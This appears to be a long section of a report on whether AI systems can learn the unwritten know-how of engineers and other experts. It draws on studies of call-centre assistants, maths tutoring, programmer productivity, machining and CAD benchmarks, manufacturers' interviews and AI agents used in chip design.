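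Some of these systems produce new knowledge that can be put into words soon after the trials. *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that ran 18 experiments on growing a crystalline film and reported that it grew best between 650 and 690 °C. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* presents rules that researchers extracted from an algorithm's trials on another material. A person following the rules nearly matched the algorithm's result after 58 runs and, according to Penkov and colleagues, later did better.

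### What a trial costs

In all this work, engineers with tacit knowledge need fewer trials because they know where to look. But a system that can run enough trials may work without the engineer. How far tacit knowledge protects engineers from automation therefore depends on how much time and money a trial takes and how well a simulation can replace it.

Simulations usually need some physical trials too. *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (Jia, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adjusted an etching simulator to match a small number of real measurements. The simulator could then predict the depth and wall angle of holes for other hole sizes or numbers of etching cycles. But each recipe needed its own calibration, because the simulator's correct internal values cannot be read from the machine's settings. Measurements may also go out of date. Kanarik said that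 the same recipe would probably give a different result three years later, because of variables that nobody tracks.

Trials are riskier in a working factory than in a laboratory. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) points out that contamination or a drop in yield can spread through several production steps before anyone detects it. A company might let an AI system waste wafers on a separate machine but not on one that handles customers' chips.

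Lam still plans to expand its capacity for physical trials by more than half over five years, and its laboratories already support more than a million experiments a year, according to Electronics360's *Lam Research to invest $3 billion on R&D lab network* (2026). Few makers of other hardware can run nearly that many experiments. A pump company that could test one seal a week would need more than three years to run the 174 trials that the dicing algorithm made in three weeks.

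## Call-centre agents, tutors and programmers: whether AI can learn what experts cannot say

A company that cannot run many trials could instead train an AI system on what its engineers have already done. The most direct tests of whether AI can learn unspoken knowledge from records of work come from customer support, maths tutoring and programming, not hardware. The records in these fields are much better than those at most engineering firms, so the tests show what AI can learn in favourable conditions.

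### An assistant trained on the best agents' chats

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a large American software firm, most of them based in the Philippines. The agents answered technical questions from small businesses in online chats of about 40 minutes, and spent much of that time working out what was wrong. The best agents often asked more questions before settling on a diagnosis, which took longer at first but meant they wasted less time on the wrong problem. Coaching did not pass on such habits very well. Managers were short of time and often told weak agents to handle chats faster without explaining how.

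A supplier took one of OpenAI's GPT language models and trained it further on past chats. The training data included how each chat turned out, how long it took and whether the firm considered the agent a top performer. Nobody had to write down what made the top performers good. During a chat, the resulting assistant suggested replies and linked to the firm's technical documents. Agents could ignore the suggestions, and on average followed 38% of them.

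The firm introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet. The assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled fifth of agents solved 36% more, while the most skilled fifth solved no more than before and saw their resolution rates and customer ratings fall slightly. New agents, who started at about 1.8 problems an hour, reached 2.5 in two months with the assistant and in eight to ten months without it. Managers decided who got the assistant first, which could have biased the comparison, but an earlier pilot that gave it to 22 agents at random produced gains of similar size.

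This is the pattern to expect if the assistant had picked up the best agents' habits and passed them on. To check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the text of the chats on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The similarity between weak and strong agents rose from 0.55 to 0.61. A strong agent's own chats from before and after the change scored only 0.67, so the weak agents had closed about half the gap to that level. Some of the increase could come from agents pasting in the same suggestions, but the weak agents' wording changed more than the strong agents' did, so the suggestions were probably closer to how the strong agents already wrote.

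A better test came when technical failures stopped the assistant from working for a few minutes or hours. During these outages, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Only those who had followed its suggestions closely improved in this way, so they seem to have learned something by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers reacted. The estimates are imprecise, though, and cover only how long a chat took, not whether the agent solved the problem.

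Some of the 15% gain had little to do with tacit knowledge. The assistant found relevant documents quickly and made the agents' English more fluent, especially in the Philippines. The study doesn't separate these benefits from those of spreading the best agents' unspoken habits. It is good evidence that AI can spread such habits without anyone stating them, but it doesn't show that they account for most of the gain.

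The best agents had little to learn from an assistant that imitated them, but they came to follow its suggestions as often as everyone else, and the quality of their work fell slightly. The assistant could eventually get worse as a result, because the supplier kept training it on these agents' chats, which now contained less of their own work. The study found no such decline during the period it covered. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of top performers.

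### Teaching steps inferred from tutors' replies

In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to put experts' knowledge into words, which the call-centre assistant had not done. They used 700 online conversations between tutors and American primary-school pupils, each ending with a pupil's mistake. For each mistake, they had the original reply from a novice tutor and another from an expert. In one conversation, the pupil said that a boy who had four cookies and ate three had ten left. The novice said it was a good try and awarded a point, while the expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that the boy ate.

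The researchers who compiled the conversations had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. The version of that thinking they used had eight steps, such as acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt.

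They then recruited people online who had never tutored maths, randomly assigned them to five groups with different guidance, and had each person reply to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how far each group's average score fell below that of the experts' replies.

| Guidance | Novices | Points below the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
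| Steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| Steps GPT-4o inferred from conversations, limited to three | 94 | 0.46 |
| Steps the experts had stated in interviews | 87 | 0.43 |
| Steps GPT-4o inferred from conversations, with no set number | 91 | −0.09 |

The novices in the last row scored about as well as the experts and 0.52 points higher than the novices who had the experts' stated steps. Seeing the conversations made a difference only when GPT-4o could choose its own number of steps.

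The study's title overstates this result. The advantage in caring was clear, at 0.82 points, but the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. One of the inferred steps was to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the novices' replies opened with something like "Great job". The experts could already put this into words, since their own framework mentions encouraging the student, but only as one of about ten options under a single step. Novices probably find a direct instruction easier to follow than a list of options, and the experts might have done just as well if somebody had asked them for a checklist.

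Another weakness is that GPT-4o both wrote the steps and marked the replies. A model from another company, xAI's Grok, gave similar results. Eight people with tutoring experience also rated 40 replies, and their ratings agreed well with GPT-4o's on caring (a correlation of 0.79) but less well on usefulness (0.54). Nobody measured whether a pupil learned anything, and the novices wrote only short replies in a single session.

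Better evidence that GPT-4o found something specific to maths teaching comes from the replies it wrote itself. The inferred steps made these replies 0.4 to 0.6 points more useful than general advice from two university websites on correcting students did. When GPT-4o inferred the steps from only one to three conversations, its replies were worse and their quality varied a good deal. Quality levelled off once it had enough conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model, did no better with steps it had inferred than with no steps.

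### Programmers working on code they knew

Both of these studies found large gains for beginners. METR, where Ajeya Cotra works, tested whether AI could help people who already had years of unwritten knowledge. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 programmers to do 246 real tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a random draw decided whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

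The researchers considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including that the AI lacked the programmers' undocumented knowledge of the code. One programmer compared the AI to a new contributor who edits the wrong place. Another explained that the model lacked the information it needed to keep a particular line, which handled an odd case of compatibility with older versions. The model could read the line, but the reason for it lay in data that the programmer knew and the model had never been given. Similarly, an engineer can often read a tolerance on an old pump drawing without knowing the reason for it.

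The programmers also lost more time on familiar kinds of task. On unfamiliar ones the AI could help a great deal, and one programmer thought it had saved him three hours on a tool he had never used. But the evidence for any one cause of the slowdown is weak, since it comes from interviews and comparisons between small groups of tasks. The AI's unreliability may have mattered as much. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

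The slowdown seems to have disappeared with newer tools. In a second trial, begun in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for ten programmers from the first trial and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, with margins of error of −38% to +9% and −15% to +9%.

METR calls these figures unreliable and thinks the true gains were probably larger. Many programmers would not take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also put some off. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back tasks they were unwilling to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. Some let an agent work on one task while they did another, so they could not say how long each had taken.

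People's own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's staff, who knew how far the programmers in the first trial had misjudged their speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

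Between the two trials, more programmers had started using agents such as Claude Code, which can carry out much of a task by themselves. METR's results don't show whether these agents had acquired the unwritten knowledge, worked without it, or were just more reliable. Agents can often work without it in software, because an agent that deletes a necessary line can run the tests and see what breaks. Some of the new recruits worked on smaller and younger projects, so they should have gained more than the returning programmers if old and complicated projects had been the main obstacle. They appear to have gained less, but the estimates are too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

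### An agent that asks the staff

When the records leave out the reason for a line of code or a tolerance, an AI system could ask the people who know it. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that questions employees to document a table of company data. It starts near the bottom of the hierarchy to avoid bothering senior people. After each answer it updates its description of the table, scores the result, lists the gaps and decides what to ask next. If someone mentions a colleague who may know more, it goes to that colleague.

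Zuin and colleagues tested the agent in 864 simulated companies of 20 to 200 employees. In each company, one employee knew everything about the table, and fragments of this knowledge had spread to others like a rumour. The agent reached the fully informed employee in only about 30% of runs, but its final description mentioned every column of the table in 94.9% of all runs. It could often piece the description together from people who each knew a part.

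The agent knew the column names from the start, which makes the 94.9% less impressive. A language model that compared the agent's descriptions with the originals gave them 4.4 out of 5 for faithfulness but only 2.7 for coherence. The employees were also language models, and each had received its share of the facts in writing. The experiment therefore tested whether an agent can find and combine knowledge that people can state, which is relational knowledge in Collins's scheme. It provides little evidence about knowledge they cannot state, or about staff who are busy, have forgotten, or would rather not tell. The researchers were starting to try the agent on real employees at their company, Kunumi, and reported better documentation but no figures.

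### Many cases, visible work and clear results

AI learned from call-centre records and tutors' replies because there were enough cases, the records showed what the experts did, and someone could judge the results. Hardware engineering meets each of these conditions in some areas but not in others.

AI needs many recorded cases to learn what experts cannot say. The call-centre study covered 3 million chats, but some problems were still too rare for the assistant to learn well. It shortened chats by about 14% for moderately rare problems but by 11% for the rarest, and it made no suggestion when it had too little data. A hypothetical pump company that completes six designs a year would have only 120 after two decades, some of them for materials it no longer uses.

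But each design contains hundreds of smaller decisions, such as the choice of a seal or the thickness of a wall. The tutoring study suggests that a model already trained on the subject can learn from a few hundred examples, so a company might have enough examples of decisions that recur in every pump. It would have far fewer examples of decisions about how the whole product fits together, because engineers make these perhaps once per project. Kasper lacked this architectural knowledge when it added a proximity mode to its aligner.

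Hardware engineering leaves a less complete record than customer support or programming. The text of a support chat contains nearly everything the agent does for the customer. A program's history preserves each change to the code, though METR's programmers still knew things that it left out. A hardware drawing shows the wall thickness that the engineer chose, but not the thinner wall that the engineer rejected after talking to the foundry. A machinist's feel for how hard to clamp a housing isn't recorded unless someone measures the force. Engineering firms also often keep patchy records of things they could easily record in full.

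A support chat succeeds or fails within about an hour, so somebody can soon judge the result. The firm also gave each new chat to whichever agent was free, so good and bad agents faced similar problems and their results were comparable. But if engineering managers give the hardest projects to their best people, a system that judges engineers by how their products turn out might learn to imitate those who had the easy projects.

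Hardware results can also take years to arrive, so a company would be tempted to train an AI system on a quicker judgement, such as a reviewer's score for each drawing. In the tutoring study, the quicker judgement was GPT-4o's score, and the novices improved mainly by sounding kinder. An AI system trained on reviewers' scores might learn to produce drawings that look right to reviewers even if the pumps built from them leak.

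High-volume production comes closest to meeting all three conditions. Car plants and chip factories can keep detailed records of defects and measurements, though some manual adjustments go unrecorded. Designing a new product is the hardest case. An agent like Zuin and colleagues' could make it somewhat easier by asking engineers for their reasons on the day they choose a wall thickness, instead of years later, after they have moved to another firm. The company would still have to wait for the pumps to wear out to learn which reasons were good.

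## Machining a metal part: what models and company records lack

Machining, or cutting metal parts to shape, meets only some of the conditions for learning from records. A small machine shop can measure a finished part within minutes, but it may make only a few copies of each part. The program that moves the cutting tool records every cut, but not why the machinist chose it.

### How a machinist plans a part

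Suppose a shop receives an order for the pump housing. A milling machine cuts a clamped block with a spinning tool, while a lathe spins the part against a tool that does not turn. The machinist has to work out how to hold the block, because no tool can cut the metal under the clamp. Most parts therefore need several set-ups, each with the part clamped a different way round. To keep the features in line, the machinist measures each new position from a surface that is already accurate, never from the rough outside of the block.

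The order of the cuts matters because each cut changes the metal left for the next. Heavy roughing cuts come before light finishing cuts, and a wall is easier to cut while thick metal still supports it. A cutter is short and sits in a much wider holder, so it may not reach the bottom of a deep, narrow slot even when the bottom is visible. Speed and depth of cut depend on the metal and the tool. If the part or the tool is too slender for the force on it, it bends or vibrates, leaving a rougher surface and less accurate dimensions. Machinists call this vibration chatter. A longer cutter reaches further but chatters more easily.

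### Cutting the right shape in simulation

The best general-purpose models can now handle most of the geometry. *MillBill* (November 2026) tested AI systems on 100 parts from an online library, 90 of which needed more than one set-up. Each system received a 3D model of the part, the starting block, the type of metal and a list of tools, and had to write the programs for the machine. A simulator then ran the programs and measured how much of the part's surface came within 0.1 mm of the design.

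| Who planned the cuts | Surface within 0.1 mm |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, writing its own code | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, writing its own code | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing its own code | 94.3% |
| Geometry software following standard shop rules | 97.0% |
| The same software, with Qwen3.8-27B revising the plan | 97.4% |

These are averages over surface area, so they don't show how many parts would have been usable. A small gouge across the sealing face would ruin an otherwise perfect pump housing. The models that wrote their own code went wrong mainly when converting coordinates after turning the part on its side. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, scored lower than the 10.6% an uncut block would have scored.

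In the last two rows, software computed every tool path, and the plan started from written rules of ordinary shop practice, such as roughing before finishing. The language model added less than half a percentage point, so explicit rules and geometry were enough for nearly everything the simulator could measure. But the comparison with GPT-6 Astra is closer than it looks, because the full system could revise its plan twice after seeing the simulated result. The full system's first attempts scored 95.6%. At a stricter tolerance of 0.05 mm, GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher than even the revised plans.

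In the simulation, the block never slips in its clamp, bends or vibrates, and the tool never wears. *MillBill* acknowledges that, as a result, a program may pass in simulation but fail on a real machine. The test leaves out most of what a machinist learns by working at a real machine.

### Seeing, physical reasoning and trade knowledge

An older and much smaller test did cover clamping and chatter. In *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*, Karvonen (2025) gave the leading models of April 2025 a picture of one small brass part and asked them to plan how to machine it. Karvonen, an AI researcher who used to machine prototype parts for rocket engines, thought most machinists would find the job routine. Every model made serious mistakes. The mistakes were of three kinds.

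Most of the models missed holes and flat areas on the part, or described holes that did not exist. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the main features, and it did so in only about one attempt in four. Models' vision has improved a great deal since then. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, September 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra matched people at spatial reasoning in two dimensions, scoring 96.0 to their 95.8, and came close in three, scoring 89.6 to their 94.1. Models are still weak at exact measurement. When the best general model reconstructed a 3D scene from several views, its error was about 2.3 times that of a specialised model.

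Even when Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the part correctly, its physical reasoning failed. It usually proposed clamping one end in a block, machining some features, then turning the block and drilling a hole through the side of the part. But the hole belonged in the end that the block was still covering. Karvonen repeated the test with 2026 models, including Claude Fable 5 but apparently not GPT-6 Astra, and saw little or no progress in physical reasoning. A DeepSeek model identified the side hole but proposed standing the part on end to drill it.

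Other models of 2026 sometimes succeeded when they had exact dimensions. In *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, Andy describes a test in which a mechanical engineer gave them engineering drawings of two parts to make on a lathe and marked each plan on 30 to 50 points. Nearly any error would spoil the part. The models sometimes produced a workable plan for the simpler part but never for the harder one. All of them rejected a metal bar that was long enough for the part but left only 5 mm to hold it by. When they failed, it was often because they left out a step they had included in other attempts, such as supporting the far end of the part. Asking them to check their own work did not help.

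The third kind of mistake came from a lack of trade knowledge. The brass part was more than ten times as long as it was wide, and machinists start to worry about chatter at about three times. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not account for this risk. When Karvonen pointed it out, the model suggested the textbook remedy, a support pressed against the far end, which could easily have bowed such a thin piece of soft brass. Machinists learn from their mentors to start instead with a bar four times as thick as the part and cut it to its final diameter in a single deep pass, so that the uncut bar keeps supporting the metal at the point of the cut. This contradicts the usual advice to take several light passes.

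Karvonen explained the trick in a few sentences, so in Collins's scheme it is relational knowledge, and a model can now read about it. But the whole stock of such tricks is hard to write down, because nobody thinks of most of them until they machine a part that needs them. Karvonen's evidence comes from one part and one judge, with no formal scoring, so it is better at showing what kinds of mistakes models make than how often they make them.

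### Designs that meet only the stated requirements

Models also miss unstated requirements when they design parts. In *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra in October on computer-aided design (CAD) cases from engineering practice. The model met every listed requirement in all 12 designs it made from written descriptions. But some had gaps where parts should have joined, or a drive component that nothing held in place. An engineer would not think to write that parts must join or be held in place, because any colleague would assume it.

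The model had similar trouble with existing parts. It identified all the holes, slots and other machined features correctly in three of six cases, and in another it mistook the outside of a cylinder for a hole. It also had to rebuild 11 finished shapes as editable models, in which changing one dimension should update everything that depends on it. Only four of its models were valid and survived all ten test changes. In one model, making a housing deeper filled in its holes. The finished shape shows where a hole is but lacks a small piece of architectural knowledge, that the hole has to stay open.

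There were too few cases for the exact success rates to mean much. Recognising the features of a single part was also slow, taking between 24 minutes and two hours.

### Where the training data might come from

Developers could train models on real machining jobs if they could get the records. Andy suspects that the old hard drives of the world's machine shops hold an enormous set of drawings paired with the programs that made the parts. Researchers have collected a much smaller set so far. In *CNCGEN*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) kept their 800 records of real jobs for testing and generated about 50,000 artificial ones for training. The artificial jobs follow fixed rules about how to mill standard parts, so they can't contain tricks that the rules leave out.

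An AI system could instead learn by cutting metal, but mistakes are expensive. Karvonen caused thousands of dollars of damage while learning the trade, and writes that one mistake can cost hundreds of thousands.

### Scattered data, security rules and closed software

Companies that want to use their own records face more ordinary obstacles. Edwards, Bauer and colleagues conducted 33 interviews at 28 organisations for *Agentic AI in Engineering and Manufacturing*, an MIT study published in March 2026. Six were large organisations such as NASA, 14 were small or medium-sized engineering firms and manufacturers, and eight developed AI or engineering software.

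Many interviewees said that the most valuable knowledge was in people's heads. The technology chief of Inkbit, which makes 3D printers, said that standard knowledge was usually well documented, whereas the "craftier" kind was not. But companies consistently described their data as a bigger problem than the AI. One engineer at a large organisation interviewed 22 of its specialists and found 26 sources of data. Finding an old design there could take weeks or months, and often meant tracking down the person who had made it. One interviewee called this "people archaeology". The designs are explicit knowledge, but finding them depends on transactive memory (knowing who knows what), which disappears as people leave.

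Security rules keep other records away from the best models. Defence contractors may have to store designs on computers with no outside connection, or on removable drives locked in a safe, so they can't send the designs to an AI company's servers. Much engineering software is also hard for an AI agent to operate, because its makers assumed that a person would click through menus. A NASA engineer pointed out that machine shops also have no standard interface through which software could place an order.

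Four of the five contract manufacturers had written their own programs to automate repetitive work. Some found the programs hard to maintain, in one case because the programmer had quit years earlier and left few notes. That company now depended on unwritten knowledge of how its program worked.

Edwards and colleagues approached organisations that were already active in the field and then followed up referrals, so their sample is neither large nor random. It is good evidence that these obstacles exist and that very different organisations meet them, but it can't show how common each obstacle is or how much faster automation would go without it. Firms that sell AI also have a reason to blame their customers' data, although the head of Alloy Specialties, a machining company, blamed the data too. Interviewees who complained about models' poor spatial reasoning had not seen GPT-6 Astra.

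Only one of these obstacles, the knowledge in people's heads, is tacit. A company can fix scattered files and closed software by spending money, and it can get around many of the security rules by running a model on its own computers, as *MillBill* did. These problems may delay automation for years, but a company with good records and modern software could avoid much of the delay.

### Interviewing engineers before they retire

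Some organisations plan to interview senior engineers before they leave. A NASA engineer suggested to Edwards and colleagues that AI could reduce an hour of conversation to the few things that were new. Such an interview should capture something like the thick brass bar, if somebody asks about slender parts, but not something like the Fogbank impurity, which the makers had never noticed. The study reports no test of this idea, so nobody knows how much of an expert's knowledge the interviews would capture.

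Recorded knowledge also goes out of date. The same study quotes a NASA engineer who asked what would happen to the record when a new adhesive came along. A working expert would try the adhesive and update their advice, but a file of interviews would still contain the old advice until someone corrected it, and the company is losing the people who know enough to do that.

Past designs may not be worth imitating anyway. An engineer at a large firm doubted that anyone should train AI on expert designs, because the designer "was making a lot of stuff up, even though he's one of our best". Experts improvise when they are short of time or information, and a design that worked was not necessarily good. Some organisations would rather use old designs only as inspiration, have software optimise new ones against the laws of physics, and have experts check the results. That avoids copying old compromises,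 but the software can only account for effects that someone has included in the simulation. A wall that looks needlessly thick may be a mistake, or an engineer may have thickened it because the housing once bent in the clamp. Records of how each design performed would help to distinguish good choices from mistakes, as the outcomes of chats did for the call-centre assistant.

### Who will have the experience?

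Small machine shops may not have long to record what their people know. The head of Alloy Specialties told Edwards and colleagues that employees at these shops are about 55 on average, that owners are in their 60s, and that "we're on the precipice of a mass retirement". This is one executive's estimate, but other interviewees in aerospace and defence were also worried about retirements.

Fewer beginners are starting out in some other occupations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks language models could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore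 about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Employers were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the study found no sign of widespread job losses.

One possible explanation is that AI replaces codified knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate offers, but makes tacit knowledge more useful. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge and rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge.

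*Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) turns this idea into a model. The codified knowledge available for a job is

Z = E + M

where E is what the worker learned through education and M is what AI supplies. A larger M makes E less scarce, so schooling is worth less. If codified and practical knowledge also complement each other strongly enough, a larger M makes practice worth more. The model assumes this last condition and does not derive it from data, so it shows that the explanation is consistent, not that it is true.

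There are several rival explanations for the gap. It shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for education, which could mean that graduates in general are struggling, or that AI is replacing what education provides. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data. Higher interest rates and remote work are weaker explanations, because the gap remains after allowing for either and kept widening long after interest rates peaked. For the euro area, *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites the European Central Bank, which blames an ordinary economic slowdown. It also cites an OECD finding that the role of language models in young people's difficulties "appears to be limited". Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

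The payroll evidence has little bearing on machinists, because language models can presumably do less of their work than of a programmer's or a customer-service agent's. It matters more for engineers who spend their days on drawings, calculations and reports. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) warns that if beginners keep losing out, one generation may fail to pass its knowledge on to the next. Nearly all the organisations that Edwards and colleagues interviewed expected experienced engineers to check what AI produces. Those engineers learned to spot a bad drawing partly by making and correcting their own, and firms are now most inclined to give that work to AI.

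## Designing chips with AI agents

Chip designers can check far more of their work in software than machinists can. Programs simulate the circuit, compare the layout with it and test whether a factory could make the chip, so an AI agent can find many of its own mistakes before manufacturing starts. Chip design should therefore be the branch of hardware engineering where agents are most likely to manage without engineers' tacit knowledge.

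### From an idea to a working chip

Architects begin the design of a digital chip by deciding what the chip is for, how many processing units and how much memory it needs, and how data will move between them. Engineers then describe the logic in register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which sets out what each part does at every tick of the chip's clock. Verification engineers write tests to check whether the code meets the specification. Layout software turns the code into transistors and wires, and engineers steer it until signals arrive on time and the chip is small and cool enough. After a last round of checks, called sign-off, the company sends the finished design to the factory, a step called tape-out. The first chips come back months later, and engineers test them in a laboratory.

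| Step | What software can check | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Speed and power on simulated workloads | What customers will run in three years' time |
| Logic | Whether the code passes its tests | Whether the specification asks for the right thing |
| Verification | Whether the design breaks a stated rule | Which rules to state, and when to stop testing |
| Layout | Timing, power, spacing, match with the circuit | How to arrange the large blocks |
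| Tape-out | Whether the required checks have passed | Whether the remaining risk justifies a delay |
| Testing the returned chip | Whether results match the simulation | Where to look for the cause of a fault |

Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the industry, reports that writing and verifying a chip's logic can take 12 to 14 months of a two-year project. ChipAgents, a start-up that sells AI agents for this work, says verification takes about 60% of engineers' time. A mistake that reaches the factory can delay a project by months and cost more than $10 million.

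Such mistakes are common. In Wilson Research Group's 2024 survey for Siemens, only 14% of projects got their first chip right, down from 24% two years earlier. Flaws in the logic were the most common reason for making a new version. Many of these flaws were design errors, but others often came from specifications that were wrong, incomplete or still changing. Software can detect a departure from the specification much more easily than an error in the specification itself. Siemens sells verification tools, so it has an interest in alarming figures. The success rate may also have fallen partly because companies are attempting harder chips.

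Chip companies have also needed more and more researchers to sustain Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb estimated that this took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. On their figures, each researcher's contribution fell by about 7% a year. They inferred the number of researchers from companies' research spending, much of which goes on manufacturing, so the estimate is only indirect evidence about design. But it helps explain why the companies, which have kept up the pace only by hiring more researchers, are so keen to automate research.

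### Jalapeño

The best-known chip designed with AI's help is Jalapeño, which OpenAI developed with Broadcom to run language models. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the two companies had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believed was a record for an advanced high-performance chip.

The nine-month figure leaves out some of the early work. OpenAI's engineers counted from the first RTL code and dated the architecture to late 2024, according to ServeTheHome's report of a conference talk, *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) puts the time from first hiring the team to tape-out in November 2025 at about 16 months. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* considers 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out fast for such a chip. Jalapeño took about a year from concept to tape-out, which is still very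 quick for a company's first chip.

According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the AI explored different ways to implement the design, shortened the rounds of design, measurement and verification, and improved the arithmetic circuits. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, said in a talk quoted by Futurum Group that his engineers start "hundreds" of agents, which work overnight on verification, timing and area. The agents read the logs, work out what went wrong and adjust the settings of the design tools. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI made the chip's matrix engine 10% smaller and another type of processing unit 8% smaller, but did not fully specify the conditions of the comparison.

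Broadcom's engineers supplied the networking technology and the "silicon implementation", which usually means turning the logic into a layout that a factory can make. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) also reports that OpenAI did the core design while Broadcom contributed its knowledge of connectivity and other areas. Broadcom had spent a decade developing ways to package such chips, partly through its work for Google. OpenAI could therefore draw on much experience that its models did not need to have. OpenAI's two accounts do not say how much of the time saved came from AI, and there was no similar project without AI to compare it with.

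In OpenAI's tests with three public language models, the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak output as Nvidia's Blackwell systems. OpenAI supplied the numbers, though Shan and colleagues watched the tests in its laboratory. They consider Nvidia's newer Rubin chips the fairer comparison. A second version, already in the factory in August, should do about 25% more work per watt than the first. These measurements show that the team designed a good chip, but not how much the agents contributed relative to the engineers. They are also weak evidence of what current models could do, because the team finished designing the first version in November 2025.

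### Agents for sale

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens together earn more than 90% of the world's revenue from chip-design software, and all three now offer AI agents. Downing (2026), in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, notes that the companies define "autonomous" differently, but that all their agents propose changes and rely on older, established software to determine whether those changes pass.

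In September, Synopsys presented seven specialised agents that can work with a customer's own models and data. They should be generally available by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). In February, Siemens announced a toolkit that lets general coding agents such as Claude Code write RTL code, plan tests and use Siemens's verification software to find faults.

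Most of the public figures on these products concern sales. ChipAgents says that more than 120 semiconductor companies use its agents, including Micron and MediaTek, which have also invested in it. According to Huxiu, fewer than ten engineers share four or five licences in a typical trial, which lasts a year or more before the company decides whether to expand. One expert told Huxiu that the chip maker ADI pays ChipAgents $5 million a year plus a charge for use, which the expert expected to grow to around $20 million. If that is right, ADI must find the agents useful, but the spending doesn't show how many hours of engineering they save or whether ADI's chips have fewer faults.

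### Whole chips on screen

Some developers have let agents design a complete processor. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, gave their agent a 219-word list of requirements, and it produced a layout ready for tape-out in 12 hours. In simulation, the processor ran at 1.48 GHz and performed about as well as a cheap laptop processor from 2011. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) describes a successor that designed an accelerator for AI models in 80 hours. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ChipOmni*, report that their agents turned a written specification for a small processor-based system into a layout that passed physical sign-off, with no human help after the start.

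Both processors use RISC-V, an open standard with thorough documentation and many public designs. Krishna and colleagues' agent could also check its processor against a free simulator that gives the correct result for any program. Few commercial projects begin with both a complete public standard and a simulator that gives correct results.

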